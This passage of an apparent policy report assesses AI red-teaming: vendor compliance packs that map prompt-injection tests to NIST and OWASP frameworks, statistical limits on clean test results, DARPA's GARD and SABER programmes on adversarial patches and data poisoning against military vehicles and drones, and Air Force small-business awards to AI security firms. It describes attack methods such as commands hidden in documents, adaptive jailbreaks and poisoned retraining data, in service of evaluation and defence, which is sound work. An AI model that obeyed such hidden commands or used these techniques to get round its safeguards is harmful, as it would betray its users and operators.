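In that study, one language model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged the answers. If an attacker and a judge share the same blind spots, both may treat useless code as dangerous. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can hallucinate, exaggerate severity or mistake a partial success for a full one, and their software lets a person overrule the verdict. In *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, the exported file keeps both the original and corrected verdicts, with the name of the person who made the change and the date. An assessor can then check whether all the corrections favoured the vendor's customer.

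Human review of this kind mostly catches false alarms. Suppose 1,000 attacks include ten real successes, and the judge flags eight of them but also 5% of the harmless answers. The software will list about 58 findings, 50 of them false. A reviewer who reads the whole list can remove the false ones but will not see the two successes that the judge missed. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming* offers to have human researchers confirm results, which has the same weakness if they look only at what the software has flagged. Someone should also read a random sample of the answers that the judge marked as refusals.

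### Disagreement over prompt injection

Tools differ in where they place the best-known attack on language models, so the crosswalk is not a purely clerical matter. Dreadnode's tutorial and case study link the attack to Measure 2.7, while Dreadnode's *Compliance* links it only to the Measure function as a whole. AdversaryPilot's *MITRE ATLAS AI Red Teaming Planner*, which documents a small open-source tool, links it to Map 1.1 and Map 1.5.

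| Tool | Link between prompt injection and the AI RMF |
|---|---|
| Dreadnode (tutorial and case study) | Measure 2.7 |
| Dreadnode (compliance documentation) | Measure, with no subcategory |
| AdversaryPilot | Map 1.1 and Map 1.5 |
| Promptfoo | No test named prompt injection under Measure 2.7 |

Measure 2.7 is the easiest choice to defend, because NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests red-teaming for prompt injection under that measure. Under Map 1.1 an organisation documents the system's purpose and setting, and under Map 1.5 it decides how much risk to tolerate. A successful attack might be a reason to revisit both, but it is hardly evidence that the organisation has done either.

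Promptfoo tests for prompt injection when the user selects OWASP's list. When the user selects NIST's security subcategory, it runs a different set of attacks, none of which inserts a command into a document.

A tick beside "prompt injection" can be correct and still mislead, because it could refer to either of two attacks. Dreadnode marks its password findings as "prompt injection: direct", although the tester only asked the model for harmful code. OWASP's category is broad enough to include that. The logistics office is worried about a command hidden in a supply report, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection or, when the target is an agent, agent hijacking.

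A more serious fault is that Promptfoo's mapping describes Measure 2.13 as concerning transparency and tests for excessive agency under it. It uses the same test for reliability, risk tracking and user feedback. In NIST's text, Measure 2.13 is about whether an organisation's own metrics and testing processes work. NIST suggests estimating the errors in each metric and showing that it captures the concept it is supposed to measure. An office that followed this advice would compare the automated judge's verdicts with those of human readers, and attacking the assistant does not provide that comparison. Promptfoo concedes on the same page that some entries, including the one on user feedback, need procedures beyond automated testing, but it still offers a preset for them.

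NIST's *set theory relationship mapping* defines a stricter way to make crosswalks between documents. Whoever makes the crosswalk gives a reason for each link and classifies it, for example by whether one entry contains the other or only overlaps with it. Another style of mapping records whether one thing is necessary for achieving another, which NIST calls a relationship property. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) applies the set-theory method to the Generative AI Profile, linking the profile's entries to a catalogue of controls.

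Vendors could describe their tests in the same way. In an honest entry, a vendor might state that a set of prompt-injection attacks supports Measure 2.7, that other tests could support it too, and that the set doesn't cover poisoned training data or recovery after an attack. Dreadnode's labels are much cruder, because its software attaches the same predefined set of framework entries to every finding from a given type of attack.

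### Coverage and clean results

In Dreadnode's reports, coverage is the percentage of a framework's categories that the customer has tested. Dreadnode gives the example of a 17% score on OWASP's Top 10 for language models, meaning one category out of six. The six may be the categories that the product could label, since Dheekonda and colleagues list six. If so, a customer could reach 100% without testing for data poisoning, improper output handling, misinformation or weaknesses in embeddings. Weaknesses in embeddings would matter to the logistics office if its assistant uses embeddings to find documents.

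Suppose the office buys a pack that covers seven of a framework's ten categories and sends 100 prompts in each. The pack reports 70% coverage whether all 700 attacks fail or all 700 succeed. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends more informative criteria: which layers of the system the testers attacked, how deeply, and with how many test cases. It also recommends reporting the categories they left out.

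Suppose that all 100 prompt-injection attempts failed. If each attempt had the same chance *p* of success, and no result affected the next, the probability of 100 failures would be (1 − *p*)^100. This probability is 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, which is the 95% upper bound on the true success rate. The vendor would need about 300 trials without a success to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. These figures assume that the judge detects every success. If it detects only 80% of them, the bound after 100 apparently unsuccessful attempts rises to about 3.7%.

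The clean run is easily consistent with a true attack success rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The same system would pass the vendor's 100-prompt test about 37% of the time. No finite number of failed attacks can prove that a system is invulnerable, although CalypsoAI suggests that a healthcare provider could use its attack packs to demonstrate that its AI tools "are not vulnerable to leaking patient data".

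Assuming the prompts are independent also makes the result look better than it is. A pack's 100 prompts may be variations on five ideas. If prompts based on the same idea nearly always succeed or fail together, the vendor has run closer to five trials than 100, and the upper bound after five clean trials is 45%.

The 3% bound applies to prompts drawn from the same pool as the vendor's, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses each prompt after seeing the last one fail. If the assistant ignores a command in the body of a supply report, the attacker might try a table heading, then a footnote written like an official notice. Once he finds a prompt that works, he may succeed every time. If only one prompt in 10,000 got through, the average success rate would be 0.01%, but that low average would offer little protection if the attacker could find that prompt.

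Researchers have shown repeatedly how much this matters. The 13 defences that Tramèr and co-authors circumvented are one example. According to a compliance guide, *AI Red Teaming Techniques* (Leung, 2026), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did much the same to 12 published defences in October 2025. Leung writes that they could bypass 95–100% of the 12, but 95% of 12 is not a whole number, so the figures are probably attack success rates. This second-hand account is a poor source for exact numbers, but its main finding fits the earlier work.

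Packs can include adaptive attacks, as Dreadnode's does, and the results then depend on how many trials the software runs. In the case study, Tree of Attacks with Pruning needed an average of 25 trials per goal, while two other adaptive methods needed about nine. A tester who stopped every attack after five trials might well have reported a much safer model. Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* warns that success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts, the choice of prompts and the choice of judge.

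### Whether a complete report justifies an authorization

An authorizing official might reason that the pack's report is complete, so the system is secure enough to authorize. The argument needs at least these premises:

1. The vendor tested every category in the framework.
2. The categories include every serious attack on this system.
3. The tests in each category represent what a real attacker would do.
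4. The judge recorded the results correctly.
5. The vendor tested the system that the office will actually run.
6. The results leave a risk that is acceptable for this use.

A vendor can achieve full coverage of a framework's categories, and an assessor can verify it by counting, but it is much more doubtful that the categories themselves are complete. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that MITRE ATLAS, NIST's attack catalogue and OWASP's lists each cover only part of the range of threats. Cisco was introducing its own framework, so it had a reason to stress the gaps in others. Still, new kinds of attack keep appearing, and a framework can list only those known when it was written.

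The assumption that the tests represent a real attacker is the one that most clearly fails. Fixed prompts do not adapt, and a general-purpose pack does not account for the office's permissions. If the assistant quotes a stock list to a junior clerk who should not see it, the judge cannot detect the violation unless someone has told the testers which files are off-limits to which users. The judge's accuracy is easier to deal with, because the office can have people read a sample of the answers.

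Whether the vendor tested the right system is easy to overlook. Dreadnode attacks a bare model in both its tutorial and its case study. An attack that fails against the model may succeed against the whole logistics assistant, or the reverse. Dreadnode describes a report as a "point-in-time snapshot", so a newer model needs a new report.

A complete report does not show that the risk is acceptable, since every attack in it could have succeeded. Dreadnode tells its customers that a model is not ready for use if important frameworks show low coverage or high attack success rates. However, high coverage and low success rates are not enough to show that a model is ready. A 1% success rate might be tolerable in an assistant that only quotes maintenance manuals, but not in one that can order parts.

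### What shared labels are good for

Defenders of compliance packs can accept these objections and reply that the labels were meant to help people outside red-teaming understand the results, not to prove security. AdversaryPilot's documentation gives the example of three teams that call the same attack "jailbreaking", "safety bypass" and "alignment evasion". An official reading ten such reports would benefit from a common name. Gautam adds that, without a crosswalk, staff match findings to frameworks by hand in spreadsheets, which causes errors and delays.

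The value of a compliance pack also depends on what organisations would do without one. Gautam reports that fewer than half of security teams test continuously for prompt injection, citing HackerOne's early 2026 survey of 303 security leaders at large companies. HackerOne sells such tests, and the survey did not focus on government offices. But where the alternative is a vulnerability scan of the server, an office would learn something new about its assistant from even a mediocre set of prompts.

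This reply is convincing for reading reports but weaker for comparing vendors. Two reports may both list Measure 2.7 even though one vendor tried to reach a database and the other asked for a keylogger. The comparison is fair only if both products face the same attacks, with the same number of attempts and the same judge. An agency could arrange this by choosing the tests itself and running them on every product it is considering.

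Packs are better for repeating tests. Dreadnode stores the attack script and every prompt and answer, so after changing the model, the office can replay the prompts that worked before. If the office reruns the script instead, the attacking model writes new prompts as it goes. Dreadnode claims that the same campaign produces identical findings whether it is run from its terminal program, command line or Python toolkit. That is unlikely to be literally true, because language models' output usually varies between runs. The office should therefore replay the old prompts and also run the script several times, reporting the spread of success rates.

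It could then put a more useful statement than a coverage score into the authorization package, such as: "Testers who could write to one shared folder made 300 attempts to make the assistant leave out shortages, using 40 distinct ideas. Four attempts succeeded. Two people read all 300 answers. We did not test the search index for poisoning." An official who read this could ask for a test of the index before signing.

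## DARPA research on attacking and defending military AI

Several companies sell tools for attacking one's own chatbot, but an Army unit that wants to know whether an enemy could stop its driverless truck has far less choice, because few commercial customers need that test. DARPA, which dates its origins to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, funds this kind of research. It describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which announces joint work with the National Science Foundation, argues that companies neglect many AI problems that matter to national security because solving them has no immediate commercial use.

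### How a DARPA programme works

DARPA, which has no laboratories of its own, hires programme managers from universities, companies and the armed forces, usually for three to five years. A manager proposes a problem, wins money for it from the agency's leaders, publishes a broad agency announcement and chooses among the proposals. Each programme has a fixed end date. The manager usually divides the work into technical areas, so that firms can bid for the parts they do best, and appoints a separate team to test what the firms produce. The manager also looks for a transition partner, an organisation that will take over the results and pay for them from its regular budget.

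DARPA plans to attack ground vehicles and drones in its SABER programme, managed by Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel. In choosing bids under the solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA gives the most weight to technical merit, then to the contribution to its mission, and the least to cost and schedule. It tells bidders not to save money by offering low-risk ideas and junior staff. It also considers whether a bidder's intellectual property terms would make it harder for the government to pass the technology on.

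### GARD and its tools

DARPA's earlier programme in this field, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), focused on defence. DARPA announced it in 2019, when most defences protected a model against one known attack but failed against others. The agency wanted a theory of what makes a model defensible, defences that would work against broad classes of attack, and a testbed for testing those defences. Contractors included Intel, IBM, MITRE and the security firm Two Six Technologies, and the work ran until about 2024.

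DARPA has funded work on two public tools. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defences that IBM released in 2018 and developed further with DARPA funding. Armory, built by Two Six, runs the evaluations. A researcher specifies a dataset, model, attack and defence in a configuration file, and Armory tests the combination in an isolated software environment so that others can repeat the test. It reports the model's accuracy on both ordinary and attacked inputs, so the researcher can see whether a defence makes the model worse at its normal task.

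Google contributed a set of defences that its researchers knew were broken, for others to practise on. This was a sensible use of the money, because inventors in this field commonly tested their own defences too gently.

MITRE's contribution bears most directly on military use. Its researchers printed patches designed to make object detectors report objects that were not there, put them up in public places, and published more than 1,000 photographs of them, taken from various distances and angles and in varying light. They found it very hard to keep a patch effective in such uncontrolled settings, so the threat was weaker than laboratory results suggested. Some patches still worked, mostly when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and occasionally without it. As a practical defence, the researchers could also train software to flag the patches.

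As GARD ended, DARPA passed its results to the Chief Digital and AI Office. ART has lasted best. In 2020, IBM gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and later built an extension of it for the Chief Digital and AI Office's testing tools. But ART existed before GARD and had the support of a large company, so its survival is weak evidence of what DARPA's money would have achieved alone.

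### From the laboratory to the field

Bastian introduced SABER to bidders in March 2025 with a picture from a well-known 2017 experiment, in which Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. An image classifier misread the sign in every laboratory photograph and in about 85% of the frames filmed from a moving car. The second rate is still alarming, but the researchers knew the model, chose the sign and had no time limit.

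DARPA objects that such studies are run under controlled conditions and leave out how the attacker got access to the model or its inputs. In its solicitation, it calls the laboratory figures an upper bound on what an attack could do. That is fair for the same attack carried out in the field, but an enemy who also broke into the server where engineers retrain the model, for example, might do more damage than with a sticker alone.

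An operational red team therefore has to gain access to a system as well as use that access. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, identifies eight points where an attacker could interfere with a drone that finds targets. Before the drone is deployed, the attacker could alter the surroundings so that it collects misleading training data, manipulate a sensor, corrupt the sensor's feed, break into the training database or poison the model directly. Once the drone is in use, the attacker could degrade the data it receives, query the model to extract information or place an adversarial patch in its view.

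The solicitation gives the example of an attacker who gets into the store of images that engineers use for retraining and corrupts some of them, so that the model does badly in one kind of terrain but still performs well on the test range. An evaluator who tested only the finished model on that range would pass it.

DARPA calls a chain of such steps an "AI kill chain". It groups the methods as physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare (using radio and other emissions to jam or deceive sensors). A team may use any of them to get in, but the AI itself has to fail as a result. A team may hack a vehicle to steal its model's weights, or alter its sensor data so that it steers badly. Taking over the steering directly is out of scope, because that would work equally well on a vehicle with no AI.

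This boundary affects whether DARPA was right to claim that nobody was already doing the work. One of Bastian's slides reads "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist". Yet in late 2023 the United States, Britain and Australia tested robotic ground vehicles at a training area in South Australia, in a trial called TORVICE. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) reports that Australian scientists simulated electronic-warfare, electro-optical and navigation attacks on the vehicles. It also quotes a DoD official as saying the team had carried out "rigorous red teaming" of its autonomous systems.

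Jamming a vehicle's navigation does not necessarily test its AI in DARPA's sense, so the trial may not have included the combined attacks that SABER aims for. But it was still red-teaming of autonomous vehicles in the field. *SABER*, DARPA's web page for the programme, makes a more defensible version of the claim, that DoD has "a limited ability" to assess such systems.

Bastian also listed what a future red team would lack: adequate tools, tested tactics, a place to practise, and rules for certifying the team. He credited one picture on that slide to the website of ART, which DARPA had spent years helping to build. DARPA's statement to bidders that no adequate tools existed is better read as a change of purpose than as an admission of failure. ART helps researchers compute attacks on models they already have, but it does not print the patch, get it onto a battlefield or find out which model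 the enemy is running.

### Who does what in SABER

DARPA divides the participants into teams and sought bids only for the first two in the table.

| Team | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Attack developers (TT1.1) | Several contractors | Find, build and adapt ways to make the AI fail, and explain how someone would use them in the field |
| Toolkit integrator (TT1.2) | One contractor | Combine the attacks in one framework that the red team can use |
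| Blue teams (TT2) | Existing DARPA and government research performers | Supply the vehicles and drones and support the experiments |
| Government team (TT3) | Research centres, national laboratories and government experts | Plan the exercises, develop tactics, carry out the attacks and measure the results |

The integrator must make the contractors' tools work together as well as collect them. For example, one contractor might have an algorithm for designing deceptive patterns and another a printer that makes glare-resistant material. The pattern has to work in the printer's limited range of colours and in sunlight, so the integrator must feed those constraints back into the design. Bastian's eventual aim is a software agent that takes a description of a target and recommends which attacks to try.

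The government team is independent of the contractors, which is useful because no contractor evaluates its own work. However, it is not independent of the red team, since it carries out the attacks as well as designing and evaluating the exercises. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the programme's score applies to the government team as well as the contractors. DARPA could address this lack of independence by having someone outside the red team check the measurements.

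SABER does not fund defences, so a programme manager who learns from it that a drone is easy to fool will need another budget to fix the problem. The red team will share what it finds, but making the blue teams' systems more robust is out of scope. Press coverage has made this unclear. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) describes work on attack and assessment under a headline about defence.

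SABER covers discriminative AI, which interprets data, for example by deciding whether a shape is a truck or a rock. Generative models are also out of scope because, Bastian says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, companies already red-team language models but are not concentrating on the older kind of machine learning inside battlefield systems. He has a point, but the exclusion means any toolkit SABER produces will do little for an office with a document-search assistant.

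### The exercises

DARPA planned SABER as a single phase of 24 months. The teams prepare for four months, attack ground vehicles for nine and drones for another nine, and spend the last two packaging the results. Each nine-month exercise has four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. DARPA told bidders to budget for trips to Seattle and to West Point in New York State.

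In the first exercise, an autonomous vehicle drives across rough terrain to a goal while the red team tries to slow it down. The vehicle will probably have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A pattern that fools the camera may have no effect if the lidar still shows clear ground. In the second exercise, the red team tries to make small helicopter-type drones fail at tasks such as reconnaissance or a strike. These drones are likely to have only ordinary and thermal cameras, but they move in three dimensions and can approach from any direction, so the red team cannot be sure where the cameras will point.

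DARPA's documents differ slightly on how much the attackers will know. According to the solicitation, they get no passwords, planted back doors or model weights in advance. In the published answers, DARPA says it will try several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to "hidden-box", in which the attackers presumably cannot query the model. Varying the access is the better design because if an attack works only with the weights, the system's owner knows that guarding them is worth the money.

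According to the answers, the red team will also work on site, which makes crowdsourced testing difficult. DARPA will experiment with stealth, so an attack that a human supervisor would notice at once may count for less. It will also test poisoned data, but it does not guarantee that the blue team will train on the data the attackers plant. This makes the exercise more realistic, because a real enemy has no such guarantee either.

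### How DARPA scores the red team

DARPA measures success with a figure called AI Red Team Effectiveness:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

Here *P* is the target's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled to lie between zero and one. The three θ values are weights that add up to one and reflect what matters in the setting. A lower *P*, *T* or *C* gives a higher score. DARPA's baseline is the first experiment, in which the red team uses only existing tools. DARPA expects the score to be 10% higher in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

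Suppose a vehicle averages 10 km/h and an attack slows it to 6 km/h, so performance, *P*, is 0.6. Let *T* and *C* both be 0.5, with weights of one half on *P* and a quarter each on *T* and *C*. The sum in the brackets is 0.3 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.55, and the score is about 1.82. To raise the score by 40%, the team has to reduce the sum to about 0.39. It could slow the vehicle to less than 3 km/h with *T* and *C* unchanged, or leave the vehicle at 6 km/h and cut *T* and *C* to about 0.19 each.

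Both would be progress, since an enemy can use a quicker or cheaper attack more often. But the formula also rewards an attack that does nothing. If the team spent no time or money and the vehicle carried on at 10 km/h, the sum would be 0.5 and the score 2, which is 10% above the baseline and enough to meet the target for month three. The weights in this example are invented, and DARPA would hardly accept such a result, but a reader who saw only "ARTE rose by 10%" could not tell whether the attacks had become any more harmful, so DARPA should report *P*, *T* and *C* separately.

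Bastian's slides also define *P* oddly for the drones, as the mission failure rate divided by the success rate. A better attack therefore raises *P* and lowers the score. The solicitation's version avoids this problem if DARPA uses the success rate both with and without the attack.

A rising score would also be weaker evidence than it appears for DARPA's hypothesis that a red team with the new tools assesses systems better than a team without them. By month nine, the team will have spent months studying the same vehicle, so some of the improvement would have happened even with the old tools. A fairer test would give a second team the same time and access but only the tools from month one. That would cost more, and DARPA's published plan does not include it.

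### Contracts and results so far

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the first known awards came three months later. DARPA's award notice *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a $3,888,370 contract with BAE Systems on 1 February. HigherGov's contracts database entry *HR001126CE029* lists one with Lockheed Martin in the same month for up to $4,699,075. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. It is working on physical-world attacks with Scientific Systems Company.

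These total about $12.6 million. The first two contracts pay the company's costs plus a fixed fee, because DARPA considers the research too uncertain for a fixed price. HigherGov estimates that those two contracts together occupy an average of about 20 full-time staff.

The $12.6 million is only part of SABER's budget. It excludes the government team, the blue teams and any contractors whose awards have gone unnoticed. DARPA gave no total in the solicitation, and when a bidder asked how much to request, it said only that the budget was "limited". The announcements do not identify the integrator.

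If the 24 months began in February 2026, the first exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the programme would end in January 2028. Kitware's later announcement suggests that the 24 months may have begun after February. The 2026 announcements are all about contracts, and none gives the date of an exercise, a baseline score or a result. Much of this may stay secret, because the participants work at up to the Secret level, everyone at the exercises needs a clearance, and contractors must get DARPA's approval before publishing.

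The targets are also uncertain. One bidder assumed that the ground vehicles would come from RACER, a DARPA programme on off-road autonomy, and DARPA's answer neither confirmed nor corrected this. RACER's vehicles would fit the description. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes four of them searching for simulated enemies at Fort Knox in mid-October, with a human approving any shot. The testers considered them ready for deployment. If such vehicles reach soldiers in 2027, they will arrive before SABER's toolkit is finished.

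### The AI Cyber Challenge as a contrast

DARPA's best-known recent spending on AI and security was on the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that used AI to find and repair flaws in ordinary software, so the challenge did not involve red-teaming AI. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 genuine flaws. The winners, Team Atlanta, received $4 million.

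That competition used AI to find flaws in programs of the kind that run hospitals and water systems, whereas SABER teams attack the AI itself. The competition therefore does not belong in a total of federal spending on AI red-teaming, although some of its results could help indirectly. A system that finds flaws in ordinary code might find one in the software around a drone's model, and a SABER team could use that flaw to gain access.

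### Whether the capability lasts

DARPA hopes SABER will start a department-wide "ecosystem" for red-teaming AI. For that to happen, SABER's tools have to work outside the programme, and some organisation has to want them, employ people who can use them and pay for their upkeep. Owners of new weapons must also let the red team attack those weapons.

RACER is the encouraging precedent. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) names two companies that grew out of its research, Field AI and Overland AI. They may be able to survive without DARPA because farms, mines and building sites also want vehicles that drive themselves off-road. SABER's contractors have less of a civilian market, because very few civilian customers need to disable a military drone and the firms could not freely sell them a classified attack.

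SABER may not need a commercial market, though. Government staff and research centres will carry out the attacks, so the skills should remain in those institutions after the contracts end, as long as someone pays the staff to keep practising. This is an advantage over GARD, which left publicly available software but no permanent team assigned to use it on weapons.

DARPA has chosen plausible users, including US Cyber Command, an Army office that already plays the enemy in tests, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees the testing of major weapons. SIGNAL Media also lists the National Security Agency. Their interest is not a commitment. In May 2025, two months after the solicitation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to cut its staff by about half, to fewer than 50. The office can still request AI red-teaming but is probably too small to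 do much of it itself.

Getting access to systems could be just as difficult. DARPA has arranged for SABER's blue teams to hand over their vehicles, but an ordinary weapons office has little reason to invite an attack that might delay its work unless a superior or a rule requires one.

An attack toolkit goes out of date quickly because each retrained model or new sensor can defeat the old attacks. The three known contracts alone cost about $6 million a year. If SABER ends in January 2028, whoever takes over the work will need funding in fiscal year 2028. DoD would normally request that money from Congress in early 2027, when the red team would be just finishing with the ground vehicles and would not yet have attacked a drone.

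## AFWERX and small-business awards to AI security companies

Unlike DARPA, which pays contractors to invent attacks on AI, AFWERX mostly pays small firms to adapt products they already sell or hope to sell. The Air Force's small-business programme awarded 1,049 contracts worth $1.4 billion in fiscal year 2025, an average of about $1.3 million, according to Clouse's *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*. AI security firms have won some of this money, but few won it for red-teaming.

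### How SBIR and STTR work

Congress created the SBIR programme in 1982 and the STTR programme in 1992. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), any agency that spends at least $100 million a year on outside research must reserve 3.2% of that money for SBIR. An agency that spends at least $1 billion must reserve another 0.45% for STTR. An agency with an outside research budget of $10 billion would set aside $320 million for SBIR and $45 million for STTR.

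Eligible firms must be US-owned and have no more than 500 employees. Under STTR, the firm must do at least 40% of the work and its partner institution at least 30%.

Phase I funds a feasibility study and Phase II funds a prototype. Phase III is follow-on work, which the programmes do not fund. Inknowvation's *Software platform for testing AI models in real-world defense environments*, a copy of a federal award record, shows that the Air Force paid Enabled Intelligence $74,895 for a Phase I study. Many firms get stuck between Phase II and Phase III. This gap is commonly called the "valley of death", as in Wiley Rein's legal alert *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026).

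A firm can skip Phase I through a Direct-to-Phase II award if it can document that earlier work, not funded by SBIR or STTR, has shown the idea to be feasible. This suits a software company that already sells a product, but it can confuse anyone counting awards. Inknowvation's *SEAMLESS*, the record of a Direct-to-Phase II award to EDAptive Computing, lists a Phase I amount of $1, apparently a placeholder for a study that never took place.

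Agencies need permission from the Small Business Administration to make awards above certain amounts, which in late 2024 were about $314,000 for Phase I and $2.1 million for Phase II. AFWERX usually pays less. Several of its recent SBIR Phase II awards are worth $1.25 million or slightly less, including one of $1,237,484 in the official record *Automated Cyber Defense for the USAF Network*, so its own ceiling was probably $1.25 million. Phase II work usually lasts one to two years, and EDAptive had 18 months. Clouse writes that AFWERX issues most awards within three to nine months.

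One U.S. Air Force open-topic contract from 2023 requires a final report on the project's objectives, the work performed and the results. The firm keeps its technology. For 20 years after the award, the government may use the technical data and software it receives but generally may not pass them to the firm's competitors. If a firm wrote a library of attacks under such a contract, an Air Force team could use it but would probably need the firm's consent to share it with a rival tester.

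An agency may award a firm a Phase III contract without a new competition if the work derives from, extends or completes what the firm did in an earlier phase. Agencies don't have to make these awards, though firms sometimes call them a right. According to HigherGov, the Air Force Research Laboratory gave Red Six Aerospace an order worth up to $7.9 million on this basis in July 2025. USAspending, the government's spending database, shows $65 million committed to a Phase III software order that grew out of a single Phase I contract. Neither order was for AI assurance, but a firm with a Phase I study of a testing tool could use the same route.

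### Who chooses the problem

In a conventional SBIR topic, the service describes a need and firms propose ways to meet it. HigherGov's *Securing AI/ML Models Against Adversarial Threats for Advanced Command and Control (AC2)* reproduces one the Air Force published in November 2023. The Air Force wanted a prototype that would identify weaknesses to evasion, data poisoning and model extraction, and defences against them. It also asked how much computing power the defences would need. A defence that doubles a model's response time may be useless to a commander with seconds to decide. The topic was Direct-to-Phase II, so the Air Force expected bidders to have studied these attacks already.

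The Air Force began offering open topics in 2018. In an open topic, the firm proposes both the product and its military use, usually after finding an Air Force office willing to try it. This lets the service learn about products it didn't know to ask for. The drawback is that the firm's existing market shapes what it offers. The Department of the Air Force's *Small Business Innovation Research Program Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO) Direct-to-Phase-II X23.4* (2022), the terms for one such competition, lists commercial potential among the grounds for an award, along with scientific and technical merit. The commercial criterion favours a firm whose security software already sells to banks over one whose only product is a way to blind military drones.

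AFWERX has two larger awards for firms that have finished a Phase II and need more time or money before an agency buys. The Tactical Funding Increase (TACFI) has offered up to about $2 million of programme money, and the Strategic Funding Increase (STRATFI) roughly $3 million to $15 million. Both require matching funds from private investors, a government customer's non-SBIR budget, or both. The match tests demand, since someone other than AFWERX has to risk money on the product. Both awards still count as Phase II, so winning one does not mean that a product has reached an agency's regular budget. An AFRL contract list, for example, describes a TACFI award as a "special sequential SBIR Phase II".

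### What AI security firms have been paid to do

The awards below fall roughly into four types. Attack testing looks for weaknesses in an AI system before an enemy finds them. Runtime defence detects or blocks attacks on a system in use. Guardrails restrict what a model may do or answer. Monitoring checks that a model still works well, whether or not it is under attack. The first two rows come from copies of award records, and the firms reported the other amounts themselves.

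| Firm | Date | Award | Amount | Stated task | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDAptive Computing | December 2021 | Direct-to-Phase II | $999,855 | Find vulnerabilities in machine-learning systems and rank the risks | Attack testing, loosely |
| Enabled Intelligence | 2023 | Phase I | $74,895 | Test AI models in real-world defence settings | Testing, perhaps without attacks |
| Mobius Logic | Year not stated | Phase II | Not stated | Find weaknesses in opponents' AI | Attack development |
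| HiddenLayer | September 2023 | Direct-to-Phase II | $1.25 million | Install software that detects attacks on models | Runtime defence |
| HiddenLayer and University at Buffalo | February 2024 | STTR Phase II | $1.8 million | Develop AI detection and response | Runtime defence |
| Mobius Logic and University of South Florida | Year not stated | STTR Phase I | Not stated | Detect and reduce threats to language models | Runtime defence |
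| Arize AI | July 2025 | Direct-to-Phase II | About $1.2 million | Evaluate and improve an Air Force chatbot | Monitoring |
| Jaxon | December 2025 | Phase III | $1.54 million | Add guardrails to language models used in missile warning | Guardrails |
| ResilienX | June 2026 | Phase I | Not stated | Track the health of models in uncrewed aircraft | Monitoring |

None of these projects is clearly red-teaming of the government's own systems in the strict sense. EDAptive's comes closest, with software that examines the components of a machine-learning system, flags the vulnerable ones and suggests ways to reduce the risk. That resembles a vulnerability scan more than an attack by an adversary who changes tactics when the first attempt fails.

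Mobius Logic's project with the Air Force Research Laboratory aims to find flaws in the AI of enemy aircraft, according to *Mobius Logic receives AFRL SBIR Phase II award* in Intelligence Community News. The United States is therefore the adversary in this project, though the laboratory could presumably use such tools on American aircraft as well.

HiddenLayer, founded in 2022, has the best-documented awards. Daigle (2023) reports in *AI contract with U.S. Air Force will secure smart systems* that, under the first contract in the table, the company would install a detection tool, a scanner for model files and software for security audit reports. The second is a little closer to red-teaming, because HiddenLayer (2024) announced that University at Buffalo researchers would work on methods of attack. The University at Buffalo (2024) confirms the amount and says that four of its faculty members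 took part.

Mobius Logic's other project uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train a defence that can adapt to new threats to language models, according to Intelligence Community News' *Mobius Logic secures AFWERX STTR contract*. The Air Force also sponsors university work on the same problem. Vanderbilt University's *Detection, Analysis and Mitigation of Model Predicated Exploits at Runtime (DAMPER)* proposes rewriting incoming prompts to remove hidden commands while keeping the user's request. It also proposes comparing several versions of a prompt and treating inconsistencies as a sign of tampering.

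The two monitoring awards address failures that can happen without an attacker. Intelligence Community News' *Arize AI earns AFWERX direct-to-Phase II SBIR contract* describes a 12-month effort to measure the quality, safety and efficiency of answers from NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on the Air Force's unclassified network. Unmanned Systems Technology reports that ResilienX will try to detect when a drone's model becomes unreliable because conditions differ from those in training. Such a tool might also detect some attacks, since deceptive patterns produce unusual inputs too, but a careful attacker would try to make the inputs look normal.

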